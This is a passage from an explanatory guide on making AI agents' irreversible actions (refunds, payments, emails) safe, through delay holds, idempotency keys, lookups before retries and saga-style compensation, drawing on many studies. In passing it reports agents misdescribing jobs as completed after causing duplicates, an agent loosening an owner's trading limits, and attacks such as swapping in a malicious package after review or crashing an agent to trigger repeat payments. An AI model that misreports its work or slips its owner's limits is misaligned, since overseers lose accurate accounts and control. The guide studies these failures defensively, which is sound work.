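- **The cutoff is at four hours.** Paying just before it costs $14.80 in delay and risk. Holding for the full 5.1 hours costs $34.10 with the lost discount, so the company should pay before the cutoff.
- **The cutoff is at 30 minutes.** Paying before it costs $39.90, because most errors would still be unfound. The company should give up the discount and hold for 5.1 hours.

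If the action is worthless after the deadline, the company has to either release it or drop it. After one hour, the payment still has an expected loss of about $30, so the company should release it only if the payment is worth more than that.

*Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) counts an agent's action as successful only if it is correct and in time. To prevent late actions, it proposes having a slow model prepare responses to likely events in advance. The shop could similarly write and check an emergency notice before it needs one.

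Prices can move while an action waits for approval. *AllPath* (2026) describes an agent that trades shares in a practice account and needs a person to approve its orders. Approval took about 20 to 120 minutes. One order was supposed to sell a share above $1,050 but sold it at $1,038. Another was supposed to buy below $1,030 but bought at $1,034. The agent recorded that it should treat such limits as zones extending about 1% on either side. That may suit a small trade, but it would be a poor approach to a limit the owner needs the agent to keep.

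A batch can contain many copies of one error. Suppose ten $5,000 payments come from the same list, with a 1% chance that all ten are wrong and a 99% chance that all are right. The expected loss per payment is the same as for independent errors, but the best hold may be different for two reasons:

- **The error may surface sooner.** If each wrong payment has its own chance of being noticed, with a mean of two hours, somebody will notice the first after 12 minutes on average and can stop all ten. The best hold is then 58 minutes. This wouldn't have helped with the shop's test charges, since each one looked as genuine as the next.
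- **The whole loss comes at once.** The company has a 1% chance of losing $50,000. If it couldn't survive that, it should use a larger L and hold for longer.

Releasing a few items first lets people outside the company find errors that nobody inside would see. If the shop sent five of its 200 refunds and waited, a puzzled customer might reveal the mistake before the shop sent the other 195. This would protect the remaining customers but still expose the first five to any mistake.

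In a similar arrangement, called a dependency cooldown, many programmers now wait some days before installing a new version of an outside software package. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson objects that this relies on other people installing the package first and getting hacked. He proposes that the package registry instead hold every new version so that scanners and volunteers can examine it before anyone else receives it.

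Beattie and colleagues noted in 2002 that waiting would become much less effective if everybody did it. William Woodruff, who promotes cooldowns, replies that security companies have good reason to scan new packages immediately, so errors would still surface even if most users waited (reported in Brockmeier, 2026, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*). No outside company scans the shop's held refunds, so the shop has to check them itself.

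### Attackers who wait

So far, S(h) has described mistakes, which don't depend on the length of the hold, but an attacker who knows the length can plan around it. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says that malicious versions of popular packages are usually caught within hours, but that waiting does little against a backdoor that its author leaves dormant. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It was available from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024, and people downloaded it 37,100 times.

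Some attacks can't be detected during the hold because the malicious code is added afterward. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a harmless script loads an outside package without specifying a version. After reviewers approve the script, the attacker publishes a malicious version of the package, which the script installs on its next run. Specifying the version in advance would prevent this. The shop should therefore store the exact content of a staged action, including any outside files it uses, and release only that content.

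An attacker may also stop the checkers from acting. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the large rollups chose challenge periods of about seven days because a powerful attacker could block challenges on the main blockchain. A company can make this kind of attack harder by counting only the hours in which its check is working, and pausing the countdown when the monitor is down or the reviewers are away for the weekend.

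Occasional random checks can deter an attacker, but only if the penalty is large compared with the possible gain. If an attacker stands to gain z and would lose a deposit s when caught, Landis shows that the chance of a check has to exceed:

z / (z + s)

When the gain is 24 times the deposit, this is 96%, which saves little compared with checking every time.

### Estimating the detection curve

A company can estimate S(h) from its own past errors:

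1. **Choose one kind of action.** Refunds and deployments need separate curves.
2. **Count each cause once.** The shop's 60 wrong refunds are one error. Beattie and colleagues had the same difficulty with patches that appeared in several security notices. Counting one bad patch several times would have made patches look less reliable and the best wait longer.
3. **Measure from the right moment.** The clock starts when the action was ready to leave, because that is when a hold would begin. When the error first entered the agent's work may be impossible to tell. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) makes this point about silent errors, whose discovery alone doesn't show when they occurred.
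4. **Record how somebody found the error.** If the first clue was a customer's complaint, treat the error as one that a hold would never have revealed.
5. **Correct for errors not yet found.** Recent errors appear in the records only if they surfaced quickly.
6. **Look for errors that everyone missed.** Have someone examine a random sample of old actions thoroughly.
7. **Compare the costs.** Work out ch + pL·S(h) for each observed detection time and choose the lowest.

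Suppose the company has ten past errors. Nine surfaced after 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8 hours, and only an audit found the tenth. Each error accounts for $5 of the $50 expected loss, and $5 is the cost of waiting two and a half hours. It is therefore worth waiting one more hour, from hour two to hour three, to catch another error, but not five more hours, from hour three to hour eight. The best hold is just over three hours, at an expected cost of about $16.

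Skipping the fifth step makes detection look faster than it is. If the true mean is two hours and the company examines only actions that were ready two hours ago, the errors it has found will have taken about 50 minutes to detect on average, because the slower ones haven't surfaced yet.

To correct for this, let dᵢ be the time an error took to surface and aᵢ the time since its action was ready. Each error found contributes the following term, and the best estimate of λ is the value that makes the product of all these terms largest:

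g(dᵢ) / (1 − S(aᵢ))

The denominator is the chance that an error would have surfaced by now, so dividing by it accounts for errors that haven't. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* applies a version of this method to a simulated program with 1,250 bugs. After 82 days, testers had found 989, and the method correctly estimated that 261 remained. The simulated bugs surfaced at a constant rate, as the method assumed, so the estimate would probably be less accurate on real data.

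This correction can't reveal errors that never surface, so the company also needs the audit. Small audits leave a lot of doubt. If the company's usual checks had already caught all 30 errors found in an audit, they could still be missing up to about 10% of errors. Planted errors provide more data, although they may be easier to find than real ones.

Different kinds of error can take very different lengths of time to surface. Malicious versions of popular packages often surface within hours, but *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that ordinary security flaws in JavaScript packages took a median of about 71 months to become public. If those flaws surfaced at a constant rate, a three-day hold would catch roughly one in a thousand. Averaging the two kinds together would give a poor hold time for both.

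A curve can also stop being valid when the agent's pace changes. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) replayed 20 recorded coding runs through a monitor that adds up signs of trouble and lets the total fade over time. With one second between actions, the total passed the alarm level in every run and stayed above it. With 150 seconds or more, it never reached that level. A monitor that counted actions instead of seconds gave the same alarms at any pace. If a company adds human approvals that slow its agent down, it should retest its monitors and re-estimate the curve.

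Few people tune a hold this carefully. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined how projects set the cooldown in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating software packages. Of the configurations with a general delay, 64.3% set it to seven days. Each option for varying the delay by type of update was used in fewer than 10% of all configurations.

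### When to act at once

The model gives a hold of zero whenever an hour of delay costs at least pLλ, which is $25 in the payment example. The shop's faulty checkout could easily cost more, because every hour until the fix goes live, it double-charges more customers. If the fix has passed its automatic tests, and a bad fix would do no more harm than the wrong payment, the shop should deploy it immediately. Blocking a stolen password is an even clearer case, since waiting helps the thief and a mistaken block is usually easy to reverse.

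GitHub makes a similar exception. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days by default before proposing a new version, but it proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The wait helps to catch malicious releases, but delaying a security update would leave a known weakness open to attack.

An exception for urgent actions can become a way around the hold. Readers of Brockmeier's article pointed out that if maintainers can mark package updates as urgent, a malicious maintainer can too. The shop shouldn't let the agent declare its own actions urgent. The shop could instead base the exception on something it measures separately, such as the number of double charges in the last hour.

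Agents may also wait too long if they decide how long to hold. *FinalityBench* (2026) tested models on decisions such as whether to ship goods before a payment was final. The models took an irreversible step before the outcome was settled in only 0.4% of episodes, but they lost profit by waiting for payments that would have gone through.

Checking can continue after release, so the best hold is shorter when finding a problem early still limits the damage. *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems* found that a company that keeps testing after release should ship sooner and can expect a lower total cost. More bugs remain at release, but users see fewer failures because the testers find many of them first. The shop could deploy its checkout fix at once and watch for rejected orders during the first hour. Checking an email after sending it would help much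 less.

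## Releasing each effect exactly once

Once a refund has passed its checks and its hold is over, the shop must send it to Stripe and record that it did. The two steps happen on different companies' computers, so something can fail between them. Stripe may make the refund and return a confirmation that never arrives. The shop's software then times out, just as it would if the request had never reached Stripe.

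Switching the order of acting and recording doesn't help. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 96 small workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of it. Acting first risks repeating the action after a restart, and it failed in 90 workflows. Recording first risks skipping an action that never happened, and it failed in 93.

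Suppose an agent pays a supplier's bill of 800 euros and gets a timeout. Three obvious responses can each go wrong:

- **Retrying.** The bank makes the payment → the network loses the confirmation → the agent sends the payment again → the bank pays a second time. The supplier now has 1,600 euros.
- **Assuming success.** The network loses the request → the agent marks the bill as paid. The supplier has nothing.
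- **Compensating.** The network loses the request → the agent asks for the money back → the supplier refunds 800 euros it never received.

### The catalogue of anomalies

These are three of the eight anomalies that Artem Trofimov and Boris Novikov catalogue in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, their paper of September 2026:

| Anomaly | What happens | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
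| Duplicated effect | One intended action takes effect twice | A service that recognises repeated requests |
| Missing effect | A job counts as complete without an effect it needed | A reliable answer on whether the effect happened |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent compensates without knowing whether the original action happened | The same answer, before compensating |
| Residue | The agent abandons a job but one of its effects remains | Staging, or a compensation that works |
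| Premature effect | An effect goes out before it is clear that the job will go ahead | A quote, a dry run or a provisional booking |
| Contaminated effect | A completed job depends on an effect that someone later withdraws | A record of what depends on what |
| Conflicting effects | Two separate jobs change the same thing in no fixed order | Something that puts the changes in order |
| Phantom compensation | An outsider's reaction to an effect remains after the agent has compensated for it | Control over who sees the effect, and when |

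The catalogue leaves out wrong decisions, so the shop's 60 mistaken refunds are not in it. A blind refund counts as an anomaly even if the payment turns out to have gone through, because the agent was guessing when it sent the refund.

From the catalogue follow four limits on what an agent's software can guarantee if its tools reveal nothing about the state of their work:

1. **An unclear outcome may stay unclear.** Some tools can't recognise repeats, report a request's status or give a lasting confirmation. After a timeout from such a tool, every way of finishing the job carries a risk. Waiting is safe, but the job stays unfinished.
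2. **Nobody can reliably sort out conflicting irreversible effects afterwards.** If two agents publish contradictory notices, no later step can put them in a sensible order. Something has to do that before release.
3. **Compensation doesn't reach other people's reactions.** The only general protection is to control who sees an effect before it is final.
4. **Irreversible effects at different tools can't go out as one unit.** A crash between two releases can leave one effect in place without the other.

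The paper derives these limits from its definitions and leaves formal proofs for later. It finds that the standard MCP hints don't fully express any of the protections in the table. Even the hint that a call is harmless to repeat includes no identifier for recognising the repeat. A newer MCP feature gives the agent a reference number for checking on a long task, but the network can lose that number too.

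### A procedure for release

The shop can avoid most duplicated and missing refunds by having ordinary software, rather than the agent, do the following:

1. **Identify the intended action.** When the agent stages a refund, the staging service gives it a permanent identity based on its purpose, such as "refund of the second charge on order 1042". If the agent requests the same refund again, the outbox already has an entry with that identity and rejects the new one.
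2. **Attach an idempotency key.** This is an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The release service derives the key from the refund's identity and uses it for every attempt. Under Stripe's rules, a repeated key returns the original result if the request is the same and an error if it has changed.
3. **Record the attempt before sending it.** The release service saves the key, the exact request and the status "sending" where a crash can't destroy them. It changes the status to "done" only after Stripe confirms the refund. If it restarts and finds "sending", it knows that the outcome is unclear.
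4. **Look before retrying.** If the outcome is unclear, the release service asks Stripe whether the refund exists. If it does, the service records it and stops. If it doesn't, the service retries with the same key and the same content.
5. **Give unresolved cases to a person.** Meanwhile, the software can continue with customers whose refunds don't depend on the unclear one.
6. **Release the irreversible step last.** Each customer's email waits until Stripe has confirmed the refund, and the public notice goes out after the refunds.

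Trofimov and Novikov show with an example why the last step matters. An agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a non-refundable flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Both bookings succeed, the total is 100 euros over budget, and the agent can cancel only the hotel. If it had booked the hotel first and then checked the price of the flight, it could still have cancelled everything.

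*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists what the person in step 5 needs to know: which requests the agent made, which effects are certain, what else may have happened, what remains to be done and which next steps are allowed. Its experiments suggest that choosing a recovery step does not need sophisticated software. In 37 simulated cases, a controller with fixed rules safely completed 28, as many as a planner that searched several steps ahead. Two small language models completed only 9 of 58 runs when they received just the evidence, and 30 of 58 when the planner also recommended the next step.

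### How much a lookup helps

Looking before retrying prevents many duplicates. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested this on two simulated jobs. In one, an agent activated a customer's account and sent a single welcome message. In the other, it recorded an invoice. The simulator caused timeouts, delayed lookups and half-finished changes at three rates. The table shows how many of 25 runs in each setting produced a duplicate:

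| Job | Faults | Retry at once | Look, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Few | 20% | 0% |
| Activate a customer | Medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate a customer | Many | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice | Few | 32% | 0% |
| Record an invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record an invoice | Many | 76% | 20% |

When there were many faults, the share of customer jobs that ended correctly also rose, from 64% to 100%. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the other agent had instructions to retry without checking first and to leave out idempotency keys.

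The lookup seems to matter more than the retry. In a separate test, agents that retried at once succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. Agents that did a lookup first and retried only if necessary had 72% success and 28% duplicates. Agents that did a lookup but never retried did at least as well, with 80% success and 20% duplicates. A retry can repair a real failure, but it can also create a duplicate.

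A lookup can mislead the agent into sending a duplicate request if the original is still on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that no method based on lookups alone can always prevent this. Suppose an agent always finishes its job within a time T after a timeout. If the original request has failed, the agent can finish only by sending another one within T. Now suppose the original instead takes effect after a delay δ > T. Until then, every lookup gives the same answer as if the request had failed, so the agent also sends a second request in this case, and both take effect.

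Waiting solves the problem only if the provider guarantees a maximum delay Δ. If new effects take up to λ to appear in a lookup, the agent can trust the result after waiting Δ + λ. An idempotency key works without such a guarantee. Every copy of the request carries the same key, so at most one takes effect, and the agent can keep resending the request until it gets a confirmation.

The experiments in the same paper are consistent with the proof. Six leading models produced duplicates in 0.5% of runs when the service had carried out a request and only the reply was missing, and in 56% when the request was still on its way. The rate was 74% when the network delivered one request twice, which causes no error for the agent to notice. In a test with four models, making keys available for every kind of action that needed one reduced duplicates across the different faults from 28% to 4%. Agents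 retried a delayed request with its original key 432 times without causing a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the second.

Keys were also faster than waiting. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a rule of waiting an hour before checking produced exactly one effect in 84% of runs and took 50 minutes on average. Keys attached by software produced exactly one effect in 94% of runs and took a minute and a half.

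A lookup that misses recent effects can be worse than none. The leading models duplicated about 30% of the actions they could look up but only 13% of those they couldn't, because without a lookup they usually asked a person. Automatic retries by the software underneath the agent were the most harmful, reducing the share of runs with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%. The shop should turn off these retries for any request without a key.

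### When a retry is justified

Keys expire, so the shop needs a rule for retrying without one. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, consider every situation w that is consistent with what the agent can see. If W is the set of these situations, the agent may retry only if:

Protected ∨ (Ended(w) ∧ NoEffect(w) for every w in W)

Either a valid key protects the retry, or the evidence proves that the original request has ended without an effect. An answer of "not found" usually proves neither, as the number of resulting effects shows:

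| What the agent does | The original failed | The original is still running | The original worked but isn't visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The shop should therefore check what a provider's answer covers before relying on it. Zhu and colleagues distinguish looking up the current state from looking up the request itself. A bank balance, for example, can be accurate while a payment is still on its way. They also distinguish a final result from an acknowledgement of receipt.

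### Who should choose the key

A key protects the shop only if it stays the same, and language models often change it. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports that tests in another paper, *Rubicon*, found new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries after a crash.

Trofimov and Novikov studied failures that arose naturally in AppWorld, where agents write short programs that make several changes. A program can stop with an error after making some of the changes, and the agent then rewrites it and runs it again. The recovery caused harm in 30 of 143 such cases, and 20 of those 30 involved duplicates. In the other 10, the agent deleted a user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. An idempotency key would not have prevented these.

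They then replayed 17 cases with a small model that had to label each action. Labeling didn't noticeably reduce harmful recoveries, which numbered six without labels, five with them, and seven when the software also rejected every unlabeled change. The model kept giving new labels to actions it had already completed.

Deriving the key from the content of the call works better but sometimes blocks legitimate actions. A key based on the exact content would have matched 96 of the 113 duplicated changes. But it would also have matched 250 changes that the tasks required, such as putting a product back into a cart after emptying it. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues add the time period to the content:

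k = hash(agent, type of action, content, time period)

This allows the same purchase next month, but a retry gets a new key if the software recomputes it just after a period ends. An identity based on purpose, as in step 1 of the procedure, avoids both problems when the action has a natural reference such as a charge or an invoice number.

Even a model that has the right key may not use it. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key beside an invalid one. When they labeled the invalid key "Alternative key string", Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases. When they labeled it "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the valid key in only 10, used the invalid key in 11 and left the other 19 unresolved. Two stronger models always chose correctly, but the shop has no reason to show any model the keys.

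### Repeated payments after a restore

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can cause the same problem without a timeout. Zheng and colleagues, who proposed ACRFence, describe an agent that transfers $500 to Bob using a randomly generated reference number. After the bank completes the transfer, the agent contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, whose malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent then repeats the transfer with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a different payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total. He can repeat the attack to get another $500 each time.

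In a test with a simulated bank, all ten restored agents paid twice, while none of ten uninterrupted agents did. A restore can also bring back a single-use approval that the agent has already used. Both attempts to reuse such an approval succeeded when the server checked only that it was genuine, but the server rejected the reuse when it kept a list of used approvals.

ACRFence would keep a log of irreversible calls outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times, and concentrating on those that show what the agent intends, such as the amount and the recipient. There are three possible results:

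- **The call has the same purpose.** ACRFence returns the recorded reply and doesn't repeat the payment.
- **The call has a different purpose.** ACRFence blocks it and shows the agent the earlier call. The agent can proceed only by explicitly starting a new branch of work.
- **The call reuses a spent approval.** ACRFence warns the agent before it makes the call.

Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the problem but had not implemented ACRFence when they described it in March 2026, so nobody knows how often the comparison would be wrong. Two $500 payments to Bob may both be intended, and an attacker may find wording that makes a repeat look new. For payments with an invoice number, a fixed identity is simpler and more reliable.

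Checkpoints can also allow duplicates when a single step combines an external action with other work that might fail. Wu and colleagues attacked a payment workflow in LangGraph, a framework that saves its state after each step. The workflow made the payment and fetched the receipt in the same step. When the receipt didn't arrive, the framework had no record of the payment, so it ran the whole step again and paid twice under one approval.

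Such duplicates may not show up in the agent's own records. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested how five frameworks continue after an interruption. According to the documentation of one of them, CrewAI, a restore won't repeat completed work, but in the test it did repeat a completed step. CrewAI had rebuilt its state from the beginning, so the final state looked as if the step had run once. Only a separate log of outside effects revealed the duplicate. Agents' reports can also miss duplicates. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, agents described the job as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had produced a duplicate. The shop should therefore compare its list of intended refunds with Stripe's records.

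Khan also had several processes resume the same LangGraph job after a single approval. With 16 processes, the approved action happened 16 times in each of ten trials. The fix was a shared record in which one process claims the approval before any can act. With this fix and two processes on separate machines, the action happened once in each of ten trials. The shop's release service needs the same protection if it runs on more than one machine.

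### Two irreversible effects at different providers

Keys and lookups can ensure that each effect happens at most once, but not that two effects happen together. Suppose a user wants a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable concert ticket, or neither. Whichever the agent buys first, the other may sell out before the agent can buy it. Sending both requests at once doesn't help, because each seller accepts or refuses without knowing what the other has done. If only one purchase succeeds, the agent can't buy the other item or undo the purchase it made.

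The sellers can solve this by splitting each sale into two stages. In the first, each seller promises to complete the sale if asked, and keeps that promise even if its computers crash. In the second, once both have promised, the agent records its decision to buy and tells both sellers to go ahead, repeating the message until each confirms. If either seller refuses to promise, the agent releases the other from its promise and buys nothing.

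One seller that offers holds may be enough. If the airline will hold a seat, the agent can reserve it, buy the concert ticket and then confirm the flight. If the concert has sold out, the agent cancels the reservation. But if the ticket purchase times out, the agent has to find out whether the purchase went through before the airline's hold expires.

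## Repairing an effect that has already gone out

A release service can make sure that each refund goes out exactly once, but not that the refund is right. By the time the engineer recognizes the test charges, customers already have 60 wrong refunds and 60 wrong emails, and the shop has to compensate for these errors.

### Sagas

Database researchers developed the basic method for a different purpose. A database normally locks the data a transaction uses until the transaction ends, so one that runs for hours keeps everyone else waiting. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) gives the example of a customer who reserves seats on several flights, pausing after each reservation. Locking all those flights until the customer finished would stop other people from booking. The paper proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of small transactions, called a saga, in which each transaction takes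 effect immediately and has a compensating transaction that reverses it.

If the steps are T₁ to Tₙ and their compensations are C₁ to Cₙ₋₁, the database guarantees that one of these two sequences will run:

- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ
- T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁, for some j < n

Either the job finishes, or the database compensates for the completed steps, starting with the latest, because a later step may depend on an earlier one. It can compensate for steps that ran in parallel in any order, so the shop can deal with its 60 customers at the same time.

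A saga can also recover forwards, by restarting from a saved point and running the missing steps. If the shop's agent had crashed after 120 refunds from a correct list, sending the other 80 would make more sense than asking for the 120 back.

The last step needs no compensation in this scheme, because the saga is complete once that step finishes and the database never goes back to undo it. But the shop's agent had completed every step four hours before anyone found the error. An agent's job therefore needs a compensation for the last step too, and the shop has to keep the necessary details, such as refund numbers and amounts, long after the job ends.

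### Why compensation differs from rollback

A rollback restores the old state, but a compensation has to keep what others have done since. Suppose a flight has 50 reservations, a saga adds one, and another customer then books another. The compensation has to subtract one from 52, because resetting the count to 50 would erase the other customer's reservation.

People may also have seen the original effect. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest sending a second letter to explain the problem with the first, and asking the bank to stop payment on a check. They concede that it may be impossible to undo the firing of a missile.

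The compensation is an external effect, so it can fail like any other. If its code has a bug, the system can neither finish the job nor undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest supplying a second, different version of the compensation or having a programmer correct the first. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends making every step of a compensation safe to repeat, so that the compensation can be rerun if it fails partway.

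Compensation can also come too early. arc42's *saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, describes a charge that times out and goes through only after the system has refunded it.

### The wrong refunds and emails

After a late discovery, the shop can work through six steps. The numbers below are invented, with an average refund of 40 euros.

1. **Stop further releases.** The shop pauses the agent, the outbox, automatic retries and any follow-up emails. It keeps all the logs.
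2. **Find what went out.** The stored links lead from the test charges to 60 refunds and 60 emails. The shop compares these with the records of Stripe and its email provider, because the agent's own account may leave out a duplicate.
3. **Establish each outcome.** Stripe's records show that 55 refunds went through, two can still be cancelled, and three failed because the customers had closed their accounts. All 60 emails arrived.
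4. **Compensate.** The shop cancels the two refunds immediately, before the chance is gone, and prepares repayment requests for the 55 customers who received money. It asks the other five for nothing and leaves the 140 correct refunds alone.
5. **Tell those affected.** All 60 customers need a correction, including the five who received no money, because the first email promised them some. For the 55, the correction includes the repayment request.
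6. **Record the residue.** If 39 of the 55 repay, the shop is still missing 16 × 40 = 640 euros. It records who has repaid, who has refused and which cases it has written off, so that nobody asks the same customer twice.

If the shop skipped step 3, it would ask three people to return money they never received. A log of what the agent tried to do is not enough to prevent this. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models on 12 business workflows, with and without a fault in which a service carried out a request but its confirmation got lost. The agents completed 83.5% of fault-free runs. In the workflows they could complete without the fault, they recovered from it only 46.7% of the time.

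One recovery method in that test kept a journal of every attempted change but couldn't query the service to find out what had happened. It recovered in 43.9% of those runs, barely more than the 42.8% for simply retrying. In the three workflows where the service recognized repeated requests, agents using idempotency keys recovered every time. Sah and colleagues list faults during compensation as a separate class, but their experiments don't cover them.

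The repayment requests have to go through the same checks and release procedure as the original refunds. If the list of repayment requests is wrong too, the shop could demand money from someone it really did charge twice, which would probably anger that customer more than the original mistake.

Even a successful compensation does not undo people's reactions to the original effect. A customer may have spent the refund, complained publicly about the shop's bookkeeping, or lost confidence in the shop and cancelled another order. The correction can also cause new reactions, since some customers will have ignored the first email and learn of the mistake only from the second. The shop should therefore record known reactions along with the missing money. A report listing only "39 refunds recovered" would make the repair look more complete than it was.

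### Messages that users have already read

An email system built in 2003 shows how software can decide which past effects need an explanation. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, wanted to help the people who run mail servers recover from mistakes, such as a badly configured spam filter that discards good mail for hours. Their system works in three stages:

1. **Rewind.** It restores the whole server to a time before the mistake.
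2. **Repair.** The operator corrects the filter or makes any other change.
3. **Replay.** The system repeats all the mail deliveries and user requests since then on the repaired server.

The replay log records each user's intended action, such as deleting a certain message, rather than the resulting data, so the repaired server can process the same requests correctly.

After a replay, a mailbox may no longer match what the user remembers. The system compares what the user originally saw with what the replay produces. It ignores differences nobody has seen, because those are usually the benefit of the repair. If a message the user had read is now missing or altered, the system adds a new message to the mailbox with an apology and an explanation of the change.

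Users may also have acted on what they read. If someone deleted a message because of its contents and the replay changes those contents, the system cancels the deletion, tells the user and lets them decide again. Keeping an unwanted message does less harm than losing one the user might now want.

When a server rejects mail, however, the system immediately tells the sender that delivery has failed but that it will keep trying, and typically holds the final rejection for four hours. If the operator fixes the fault in that time, the message gets through. Once the final rejection has gone out, the system never delivers the message, even if the repaired server would accept it, because the sender may already have acted on the rejection.

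The shop could make the same comparison by rerunning the job on a shadow copy with a corrected list and checking the result against what each customer received. Nothing differs for 140 customers, so only the other 60 need a message about their refunds. Unlike Brown and Patterson's system, which controls the mailboxes it repairs, the shop can't change anything in its customers' inboxes. Brown and Patterson explicitly leave the problem of unsending internet email to others.

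The delayed rejection also suggests a better first email for the shop. The shop could immediately send "We are checking your order for a double charge", which is true whatever the result, and promise a refund only once it was certain.

The system's overhead was fairly low. It added about half a second to a typical session of reading mail and stored an estimated 0.45 gigabytes of log per 1,000 users a day. But repair was slow. Rewinding a server with 10,000 users took almost ten minutes, and at peak load the replay ran only 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic, so four busy hours would take about three hours to replay. Brown and Patterson expected users to accept altered mailboxes if they received an explanation, but had not tested this.

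### Robust Agent Compensation

In a saga, a programmer writes the steps and their compensations in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can write out every possible sequence. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that builds the sequence of compensations from a log of what the agent has done.

RAC attaches to an existing agent framework, and the agent's code can stay as it is. It records every tool call. When a call fails, RAC does the following:

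1. It retries the call if the error looks temporary.
2. If that fails, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job and tries that one.
3. If that fails too, it goes back through the log and compensates for the agent's earlier calls in reverse order.
4. It adds a summary of the failure and the compensations to the text the agent reads, so the agent can take them into account in its next step.

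To compensate, RAC must identify which tool undoes which. The developer can list the pairs, or a tool's supplier can add a label to its MCP description, such as one naming "cancel_flight" as the undo for "book_flight". If neither has done so, RAC uses a language model to find the pair. RAC also needs the right inputs for the undo tool, such as the confirmation number from the original booking.

If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that nothing can "unprint" a line of text, and that raising an error every time an agent prints something would disrupt normal work. They also point out that no compensation system can help with an effect that has no compensation.

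The assumption is still dangerous, because the tools whose effects are hardest to reverse are the least likely to have an undo. The shop's email tool has no "unsend" function, so RAC would treat 200 sent emails like 200 database reads. It could then report a successful rollback while every email remained in a customer's inbox. It would be safer to list every call without a known compensation and have a person review the ones that may have changed something. Perera and colleagues leave such alternatives, including asking the user, to future work.

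Three other features would cause trouble for the shop:

- **RAC compensates for everything.** It can't select part of a job, so it would try to take back the 140 correct refunds as well.
- **One failure ends the rollback.** In the published procedure, RAC returns an error as soon as a compensation fails. One customer's failed repayment could leave the rest of the job untouched.
- **A retry doesn't begin with a lookup.** If a refund succeeded but its confirmation got lost, RAC could send it again.

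RAC would also need something to trigger it, since none of the shop's tool calls failed. Developers can write prompts that make it check for errors in meaning, but the experiments mostly test failed tools and disrupted plans.

### How well RAC worked

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain agent, an agent whose prompt explained how to recover, and SagaLLM, an earlier system based on sagas. They ran each task three times, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

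The first tests simulated customer service. An agent could succeed either by completing the task or by declining it without leaving side effects. RAC succeeded in 97% of airline runs, 100% of retail runs and 99% of telecoms runs, compared with 82%, 90% and 45% for the plain agent. SagaLLM's success rates were almost the same as RAC's, but in telecoms it completed only 2% of the tasks and declined nearly all the others. RAC completed 99% of the telecoms tasks but used 76% more tokens.

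Perera and colleagues then added three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. The table combines three runs with Gemini and three with the stronger GPT-5.4:

| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine fails briefly, and a retry works | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| A machine fails permanently | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
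| The third of three flight bookings fails, and the agent must cancel the first two | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The last task is the most relevant to the shop because it requires the agent to undo several completed actions. RAC did better than the others but still failed four of six runs, including all three with the stronger model. In the Gemini runs, it recorded 15 compensations for a task that needed only two. It got through the permanent machine failure with almost no compensations. RAC's good results therefore seem to come more from orderly retries and stopping at the right time than from undoing finished work.

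Perera and colleagues report that RAC is 1.5 to 8 times as economical as SagaLLM, or better, on complex problems. In the Gemini runs of the three new tasks, RAC was always faster, but its token use ranged from an eighth of SagaLLM's to twice as much. SagaLLM's published code had failed to run, so the comparison depends on the repairs they made to it. With only three runs per task, chance could also explain many of the differences.

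### Who writes the undo and who decides to run it

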